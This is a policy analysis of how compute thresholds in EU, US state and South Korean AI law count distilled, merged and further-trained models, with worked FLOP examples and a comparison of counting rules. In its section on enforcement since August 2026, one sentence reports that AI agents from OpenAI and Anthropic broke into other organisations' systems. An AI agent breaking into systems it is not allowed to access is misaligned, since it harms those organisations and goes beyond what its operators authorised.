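If the teacher generates text for the student and the text stays private, the teacher's forward passes clearly count toward the student's training compute. In the example where the teacher generated 1 trillion tokens, the student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher generated ten tokens for every one kept, the total rises to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

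The law is less clear when the teacher scores text that people wrote. The rule on synthetic data covers forward passes "used to generate the data", and whether a list of probabilities is data in this sense is debatable. But the scoring passes contribute to the student's capabilities, so the general rule seems to include them, and none of the exemptions applies. On this reading, the student's total is again 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Without the scoring passes, it would be less than a fifth of the threshold.

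The exemption for the parent applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that a model's training compute isn't added to the total just because the model acted as a teacher. Training that counts for another reason still counts, as with the parent of the Ministral models, which also supplied their starting weights. Read literally, the phrase would let a developer leave out a model's own pre-training because the model later learned from its own outputs. That can't be the intention, since compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts.

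### When are a teacher and its student the same model?

The guidelines' section on a model's lifecycle complicates the exemption. The Commission notes that distillation, quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later develops from that run belongs to the same model.

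If a distilled student is legally the same model as its teacher, leaving the teacher's training out of the student's count looks odd. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines require the count for a distilled or quantised version to include the original model's FLOP. This is right for quantised versions, which keep the original weights in a less precise form, and for students that start from their teacher's weights.

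For a student that starts from fresh weights, the reading conflicts with the exemption, which addresses this exact question. The lifecycle section mainly concerns how long a provider must keep up duties such as updating documents and reassessing risks. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as a foundational run on a large amount of data, so a student trained on 10 trillion tokens has also had one of its own. In an earlier draft of the guidelines, the Commission's AI Office explicitly treated models from separate pre-training runs as distinct. The final version lacks that sentence, but nothing in it clearly supports treating them as the same model.

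So the annex seems the better guide to what counts towards such a student's total. The broad notion of a model could still matter when a company distils a small student from its own large model with only a little training, because the Commission might treat the student as a version of the large model, with the same duties, whatever the student's own total. A company that distils another company's model is in a different position, because the lifecycle covers only development by the original provider or on its behalf.

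A company might also keep a large teacher in-house and sell only the student. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Making training data for a commercial model could qualify as such a process. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company could say that its teacher is one of these. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

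### The one-third rule

Most people who fine-tune a model start from one that another company trained, and making each of them responsible for it as a provider would be excessive. The European Commission therefore treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

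For an original model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴. A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute instead uses a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. In this example, that modifier's limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 60 times lower.

A modifier's duties also depend on the original model. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models.

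The test is relative because a given amount of extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model. With a fixed limit, people who modify large models would reach it sooner. But a relative test applied to one step at a time can miss a large change that builds up gradually. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% of the compute behind the version it received:

| Version | Compute of the modification (FLOP) | Share of the preceding version | Share of the first model | Total so far (FLOP) |
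|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| After company 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| After company 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 39% | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| After company 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 51% | 1.32 × 10²⁵ |
| After company 4 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 66% | 1.71 × 10²⁵ |

The total compute grows by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.86, and passes 10²⁵ FLOP at the second company. But each company adds less than a third of the preceding version's compute, so none of the four is a provider by this test. If the original model stayed at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its provider isn't responsible for the later versions either.

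This result assumes that "original model" means the version each company received, but the guidelines don't define the term for chains. If it means the first model, the second company exceeds the limit with its own modification alone. The result also depends on the companies being separate and knowing the original's compute. A single company making all four modifications would presumably have to add them together, and companies that didn't know the original's compute would be far over the fixed limit. The Commission can also apply the underlying test of whether a modification changed the model significantly.

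Merging creates a more direct problem, because the merge itself takes almost no compute. Someone could take two unrelated models from different companies, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and join them as experts with a little extra training. The joined model has 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the annex, but the person who joined them used too little compute to be a provider under the one-third rule.

The Commission could resolve this in two ways. It could treat joining the models as developing a new model, which would make whoever joins them a provider in the ordinary sense. Or it could treat the second model as a modification of the first and count the compute used to train the added weights. That compute would equal 100% of the original's, well above the one-third threshold. The section on modifiers assumes a single original model, so it does not explicitly support either approach.

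### What changed from the draft

In April 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, asked for comments on a draft. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* differs from the final text on several points that affect derived models:

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model general-purpose? | Above 10²² FLOP, if it generates text or images | Above 10²³ FLOP, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
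| When does modifying an ordinary model make someone a provider? | Above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| When does modifying a systemic-risk model make someone a provider? | Above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| What if the original and the modification together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP? | The modifier has systemic-risk duties, if it can be expected to know the original's compute | No specific rule |
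| How accurate must an estimate be? | Within 5% | Within 30% |
| Does the training of a distillation parent count? | Not mentioned | No |

Most of these changes leave fewer people with duties. For an ordinary model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit for modifications rose more than a hundredfold, from 3 × 10²¹ to 3.3 × 10²³. The Commission says it raised the threshold for general-purpose models because some of the small models in its first set of examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

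The most important rule dropped from the draft is the one that added the original model's compute to the modification's. Under that rule, company 2 in the example would have had systemic-risk duties, because 7.8 × 10²⁴ and 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP together exceed the threshold. The AI Office included the rule because the original was too small to need a systemic-risk assessment, so nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model. That reason still applies, and the final guidelines contain no replacement. If a modifier becomes a provider under the one-third rule, the annex probably leads to the same sum, because the compute used to train the original weights counts too. The gap therefore affects modifiers below one third.

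The draft probably did not count a teacher's training, which Casper and colleagues would include. It never mentioned distillation, and it excluded activities carried out before the large pre-training run, which is when a developer would normally train the teacher. However, it did count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", such as synthetic data generation, and training the generator arguably feeds into the student as well. The final guidelines settled the question by explicitly exempting the teacher's training.

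The draft was more detailed about teacher models from other companies. Developers who buy synthetic data, or generate it with another company's model, may not know how much compute was used to produce it or how many samples the seller rejected. The AI Office would have let them use reasonable estimates and document the method. The final text has no special rule for this case, but its wider error margin and its general permission to approximate probably have the same effect.

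The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these are probably mistakes rather than signs that the rules changed again. It dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, yet the rules it describes match the 2025 text, including the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 and listed no newer version on 1 May 2026.

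### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Until then, a new model may be built from older models whose providers don't yet have to comply.

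The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small staff for this work, since checking one provider's compute estimate could mean going through several years of records on training runs, synthetic data and merges.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

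The second set is relevant to merged and distilled models because those summaries must name the models a provider learned from or modified. None of the reported topics is how to count compute, but Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which they can hardly do without estimating their compute. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The AI Office can also ask for the figures directly, since the technical documentation that most providers must keep includes the computational resources used in training.

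OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that a scientific panel has warned the Commission about the model. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. This power could apply to a student model that is far more capable than its own training compute suggests.

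## What do American and South Korean rules count?

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea each set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The definitions in the three state laws don't mention merging, distillation or synthetic data, so whether a derived model exceeds the threshold depends on a few general phrases about training and modification.

Three cases show what those phrases cover:

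- A merged model has two unrelated parents, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- A student is trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP, on outputs from a teacher that took 2 × 10²⁶.
- Company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and company B trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (copy in the legal archive AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model".

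New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same words. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and other material modifications | Count | Count | Count |
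| Distillation and merging | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Annual revenue that brings extra duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Start of main duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (registration), 1 January 2028 (safety framework) |

A developer's revenue affects its duties, but not whether its model counts as a frontier model. Every "frontier developer" must publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, which has more than $500 million in revenue including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. Californian legislators first set this threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A start-up that made a frontier model by merging would probably have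 only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

Only a handful of models have so far crossed the 10²⁶-operation training threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### A merge of two models below the threshold

Training the merged model's weights took a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the definition covers all the computing power used to train a model's weights, this is a frontier model. But the sentence about modifications refers in the singular to an original training run and "a preceding foundation model". On a narrower reading, one parent is the preceding model and the merge modifies it. Merging takes almost no compute, so the total then stays at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

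The broader reading seems better, though that is far from certain. The count "shall include" the original run and later modifications, which doesn't rule out counting other things. A plain average of two unrelated models would probably not be covered anyway, because a model that produces nonsense isn't adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

If the parent models share a base model, that base model should count only once. The laws refer to "the original training run" in the singular, and nothing in them suggests counting it more than once.

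Even when a merged model exceeds the threshold, the rules for frontier developers apply only if someone qualifies as one. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who trained the model or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that trained both parent models meets this test on the broader reading. A hobbyist who merges two downloaded public models doesn't, so the result could be a frontier model that has no frontier developer.

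Two companies might also agree to train one parent model each. The New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so a regulator could treat the companies as a single developer and add up their compute. California's list of definitions has no such entry.

### A cheap student of a covered teacher

A student that starts from fresh weights has its own original training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1% of the threshold. The teacher's training isn't part of that run, and the student isn't a modified version of the teacher, so the student almost certainly falls outside all three laws.

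New York originally took another approach. *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) describes the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which had two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or
- a model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model.

The bill also excluded students whose compute cost less than $5 million. On Heim and Koessler's assumption about chip rental, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student in the example would have cost around $700,000 and been excluded, but a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have counted as a frontier model with a tenth of the compute usually required. The main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so the clause would have mattered mostly for large companies distilling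 their own models and much less for small companies copying someone else's.

The amended act's definition contains neither the distillation clause nor any cost condition. S. 8828, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Readers can easily miss this change because articles about the earlier version, such as one in the National Law Review, present distillation as an explicit part of the definition.

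The change was part of a wider alignment with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the differences between the two laws generally narrowed. So the deletion isn't good evidence that New York's legislators had decided distilled models were safe. But it is now harder to argue that the remaining text covers a student model because of its teacher's training, since the legislature removed a clause written for that purpose.

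It is less clear whether the compute used to run the teacher counts. Suppose a student takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a teacher five times its size scores every token. Scoring then takes 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.07 × 10²⁶. The scoring probably counts under the European Commission's guidelines, but the state laws refer only to computing power used to train the model. That phrase fits fairly well when the teacher runs alongside the student at each training step, but less well when the teacher wrote the training text months earlier.

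A student can also start from its teacher's weights, for example when a developer prunes a frontier model and then distils the original into the pruned version. The teacher is then literally a preceding foundation model, so the student's training compute includes all 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher, however small the student becomes.

A company that keeps a large teacher in-house and sells only a small student still has duties for the teacher under these laws, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases one. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, by default every three months. European law is less clear about a developer's duties for a teacher it keeps in-house.

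### Further training by another company

If company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and company B uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to build on it, the resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and qualifies as a frontier model. But in California and New York, neither company becomes a frontier developer, with the duties that brings, on account of this model, because the test is how much compute the developer itself has used, and each used less than the threshold.

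Illinois words the test differently, defining a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. Those specifications include the original training run, so the law can be read as making B responsible for the whole 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It can also be read as a shorter version of the Californian test, since the surrounding definitions are nearly identical and the drafters may not have intended a difference.

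| Who trained the model | Model's total (FLOP) | Frontier developer in California and New York | Frontier developer in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: 9 × 10²⁵, then 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A | A |
| A: 9 × 10²⁵; B: 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Nobody | Possibly B |
| A: 2 × 10²⁶; B: 10²⁴ | 2.01 × 10²⁶ | A | A, possibly also B |
| A: 9 × 10²⁵; B: 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | B | B |

In the third row, B's status can also depend on what other models it has trained. If B has separately trained a frontier model, it is already a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Read literally, this requirement covers B's version of A's model. A company with no frontier model of its own could release the same weights without a report.

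The laws have another gap for longer chains. Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B adds 3 × 10²⁵, and C adds 2 × 10²⁵. The full total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the laws mention only modifications that "the developer" applies, and C didn't apply B's. Counting only the original run and C's own work gives 8 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold. The words "shall include" allow B's share to be counted, and a test of what went into the model would make little sense without it, but no provision expressly requires anyone to count it.

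### Who could settle the open points

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting a teacher model's training compute would make the test more complicated and the result harder to verify, at least when the teacher belongs to another company. The department can only recommend, so a new definition would need another law.

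New York's regulator has more freedom, because the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules for carrying out the law. The office could adopt a rule that each run in a merged model's lineage counts once, but it probably couldn't bring distilled models back under the act, since that would widen a definition that the legislature had narrowed. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must publish a report each year from January 2029, and can use it to recommend changes to that state's act.

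Federal law could supersede the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill from June 2026 that closely follows the three state laws but includes a minimum revenue in the definition of even an ordinary frontier developer. That would exempt hobbyists and small companies that merge or fine-tune large models, regardless of how a court read the rest of the definition. A federal executive order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models contains no compute figure and, according to Crowell & Moring, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set one.

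### Earlier American tests

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order gave no instructions for adding up the compute of models made from other models. Its definition of the models of concern also included a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. A developer can bring a model below that size by pruning or distillation, or above it by stacking layers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

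California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, dealt with modified models much more explicitly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the fine-tuner was its developer. With less fine-tuning, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to the harm it might cause. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

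Under SB 1047, someone was always responsible for a modified version of a covered model. The fixed fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was 30% of the training compute for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, close to the European one-third test, but only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The bill still had gaps. Company A's model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP wasn't covered, so Company B's addition to it didn't count as fine-tuning a covered model. A student trained from fresh weights wasn't a copy of its teacher, so it wasn't a derivative.

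Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An inexpensive model distilled from a powerful one could fit that description. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no separate test for derivative models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 as focusing primarily on the development of frontier models.

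The January 2025 export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, applied the 10²⁶ figure to the weights themselves. Anyone sending a closed model's weights above that level to most countries would have needed a licence, while published weights were exempt. This avoids the question of whether a later developer inherits earlier compute, because it doesn't matter who did the training. The holder of a merged model would have needed to know how much compute went into its weights, even if they had trained none of them. A distilled student has new weights, so the teacher's training wouldn't obviously count. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

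### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports, and its enforcement decree began on the same day, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists three conditions that a "high-performance" AI system must meet. The cumulative compute used to train it is at least 10²⁶ operations, it represents the state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. (Eichen gives the threshold in operations per second, which must be a slip, since cumulative compute is a total.)

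The Korean rule covers only systems that meet all three conditions, so overcounting compute does less harm. A merged model might reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on paper and still fall outside the rule because it performs no better than older models. The conditions don't help with undercounting, since a distilled model that matches the best models in the world still falls outside the rule if its own compute total is too low.

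The science ministry's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, specify when to assess cumulative compute, which components to include and how to calculate it, according to the law firm BKL. The list of components determines whether the compute used to train a merged model's parents or a student model's teacher counts.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes three ways to measure compute: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. These should give similar results for a model trained from scratch, but may not for a derived model. A company's hardware logs record only the computation done on its own chips, so a company that combined two downloaded models would have almost nothing to log. A theoretical estimate based on the finished model's size and data could be several times too high or too low.

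The Korean rules are clearer than the American ones about later developers. Safety duties normally fall on the developer who trained the system, but a company that substantially modifies it may become responsible instead. Eichen gives several examples from the guidelines, including changing the architecture, fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or risks, and combining it with an AI system used in a high-risk field such as healthcare. None of these examples sets a minimum amount of compute. If B adds 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could therefore acquire duties in South Korea that it wouldn't have in California.

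Another example is retraining at least a third of the model's parameters. Eichen's article has "retaining", but "retraining" makes much more sense, because nearly every modified model retains that many. The European test compares compute instead. Suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. That takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.001% of the original compute if the model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company retrains 100% of the parameters, so it meets the Korean example while using far less than a third of the original compute. A company that trains a small adapter for months may use far more compute and still retrain less than 1% of the parameters, although the change could count for another reason, such as a new risk.

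Averaging weights doesn't fit the parameter test well, because it can change every parameter without retraining any. Joining models as experts is easier to classify, since it changes the architecture. But these examples concern changes to a system that already meets the three conditions. If both parent models were below 10²⁶, the person who joins them would have to count as the developer of a new system. This is possible because Eichen reports that "developing" includes modifications that significantly affect performance. But it fits poorly with the rule that safety duties belong to whoever trained the system, since the person joining the models may have trained nothing.

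## Which counting rule should a threshold use, and can it be checked?

The American and South Korean laws leave much of a derived model's history open to interpretation, and the European guidelines leave some of it open. People who have tried to fill the gaps disagree about which work should count, and some would stop regulating model by model.

### Counting only what is in the weights

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, proposes a narrow count in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The count includes operations that contributed to the finished model and leaves out discarded versions and branches, because no information from them goes explicitly into the final weights. It also leaves out recomputation, such as repeating every forward pass to save memory, which raises the operations performed per parameter per token from 6 to about 8 but produces the same model.

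The Forum would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If a company has several variants of one foundation model above a threshold, it would report only the best one in each period of, say, six months.

For merged models, the brief's counting rule depends on whether the parts have been trained together. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result further, they become one model, and all their training computation counts. A chat model and a safety filter that have never been trained together remain two models. The brief doesn't mention averaging models' weights without further training, and it sets no minimum amount of joint training.

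It doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data either. The logic of the rule on branches would leave a teacher's training out of the count, since none of the teacher's weights end up in the student. One could argue for including it, because a student receives information from its teacher.

The case for the narrow count is that the developer already has the figures, and two people working from the same records should get nearly the same total. Heim and Koessler recommend the Forum's guidance but would count only pre-training. They add that the exact method isn't critical while training compute grows about fourfold a year. That argument works well for recomputation, where a difference of a third equals only two and a half months of growth, but poorly for teachers. In the earlier example of a student with 30 billion parameters, counting the teacher's training raises the total from 2.6 × 10²⁴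 to 2.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase equal to about 19 months of growth.

### Counting everything upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier start from the opposite default. Their seven principles require counting everything upstream of the final system, including discarded branches and teacher models, with the exceptions described earlier for free resources and pure safety work.

The main advantage of the broad rule is that a developer gains nothing by moving work from one stage to another, because the total stays the same. Under a narrow rule, a developer can lower its product's total by putting more compute into a teacher and less into the student.

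The exception for safety work also has a good reason. Suppose training a model has taken 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its developer wants to use another 1.5 × 10²³ to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Without the exception, this would push the model over the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer might skip it. But much safety training also makes a model more useful, and nobody can tell from the operations alone what the developer intended.

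With the exception for free resources, the count measures what a developer has added to what everyone could already use, so it is a bad guide to how capable the model is. A developer who uses 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP gets a total of only 10²³ FLOP.

It is also hard to say where "upstream" ends. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer who uses a regulated model to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count as regulated because of its origin, and what should happen if it designs another. The new model contains none of the old model's weights and may not have been trained on its outputs, but it might not exist without the old model.

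### Inheriting a parent's status

A law can also avoid adding altogether by giving a derived model the same legal status as its parent. California's vetoed SB 1047 did this for modified copies of covered models. Written as a counting rule, it takes the largest number instead of the sum:

credited total = max(parent 1's total, …, parent k's total, the model's own training)

Under this rule, a shared ancestor is not double counted. If ten fine-tuned copies with 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are merged, the merged model is also counted at 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total also doesn't grow along a chain of students. If the first model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each later student took less, every student is counted at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, a developer only needs to know whether each parent is above the threshold.

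The evidence on capabilities gives this rule some support. Cohere's merged model mostly scored close to its best experts, and student models that learn by matching a teacher's probabilities are usually a little worse than the teacher. The highest parent is therefore a reasonable first guess at what a derived model can do.

The rule fails when a model grows through many moderate additions. In the earlier chain of four companies, the total rose from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.71 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest single contribution was the original 6 × 10²⁴, so the inherited total never reached the threshold. A merge of two unrelated models of that size doesn't reach it either.

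Inheritance, like crediting a teacher's training in full, can cover too many models, because a student trained on just a few answers from a regulated teacher would be regulated too. A workable version needs a minimum contribution from the teacher or a minimum amount of training for the student, such as the minimum cost in New York's deleted distillation clause.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests adjusting the student's own total instead. It advises regulators to allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses an existing model, for instance by distillation. The student with 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as having up to 2.6 × 10²⁵, and nobody would need the teacher's figure.

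Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar suggestion for model expansion, which means enlarging a trained model and training it further. They put the saving at 20% to 76%, so a regulator would divide the compute by between 0.8 and 0.24. A model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵, which could put it on either side of the European threshold. They warn that the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. A fixed factor would also be inaccurate for distillation, because distillation's advantage over ordinary training shrinks as the student model trains for longer.

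An earlier draft of SB 1047 went further in this direction. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This is a threshold on effective compute. It would cover a highly capable student model regardless of which models it was distilled from, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply.

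### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would assign duties based on the size of the company rather than the size of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and that a law could use spending on compute instead.

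They compare AI companies to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole institution. They think AI is more like finance, because its risks also depend on how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and combines its models.

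For merged and distilled models, the biggest advantage is that nobody has to decide where one model ends and another begins. A company that merges new weights every week could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in its models. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it calls them releasing a new model or changing an old one. The same duties apply to a teacher model the company keeps in-house and the student model it sells.

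Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that attempts by the few frontier companies would be obvious.

They take another objection more seriously and admit that they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, for example through distillation, many of the developers will be small. Even at the frontier, $1 billion may be a high limit. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumption about chip rental, 10²⁷ operations cost about $700 million. A company could train a model with ten times the compute of the American threshold and still have $300 million to spend on everything else before reaching the limit.

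A law could also combine the two approaches by applying the duties to the whole company once it has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, but someone would still have to decide what counts towards the 10²⁶.

### Four models under four rules

The following cases mostly use figures from earlier examples, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP:

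- **Merge from one base.** A company trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes 72 copies with 10²³ each, and averages the best ten.
- **Student of its own teacher.** A company trains a student with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on text that its own teacher used 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write. The teacher's training took 2 × 10²⁵.
- **Student of a paid teacher.** A start-up trains the same student, but buys the text from the teacher's owner.
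- **Built on open weights.** A start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10²⁴.

The table assumes the companies in the first two cases each spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and the start-ups spend less. It also assumes inheritance applies to students as well as modified copies.

| Case | Narrow count | Everything upstream | Highest parent | Company |
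|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge from one base | 7 × 10²⁴, not covered | 1.32 × 10²⁵, covered | 6.1 × 10²⁴, not covered | Covered |
| Student of its own teacher | 1.8 × 10²⁴, not covered | 2.26 × 10²⁵, covered | 2 × 10²⁵, covered | Covered |
| Student of a paid teacher | 1.8 × 10²⁴, not covered | 2.26 × 10²⁵, covered | 2 × 10²⁵, covered | Not covered |
| Built on open weights | 1.1 × 10²⁵, covered | 2 × 10²⁴, not covered | 9 × 10²⁴, not covered | Not covered |

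(For the students, the narrow count rises to 2.6 × 10²⁴ if it includes generating the text.)

Each rule covers a different set of models. The narrow count covers only the model built on open weights, which is the one model that no other rule covers.

In the first case, the narrow and broad counts differ only by the 62 discarded copies. Those copies added nothing to the merged weights, so the narrow count seems better for a capability threshold.

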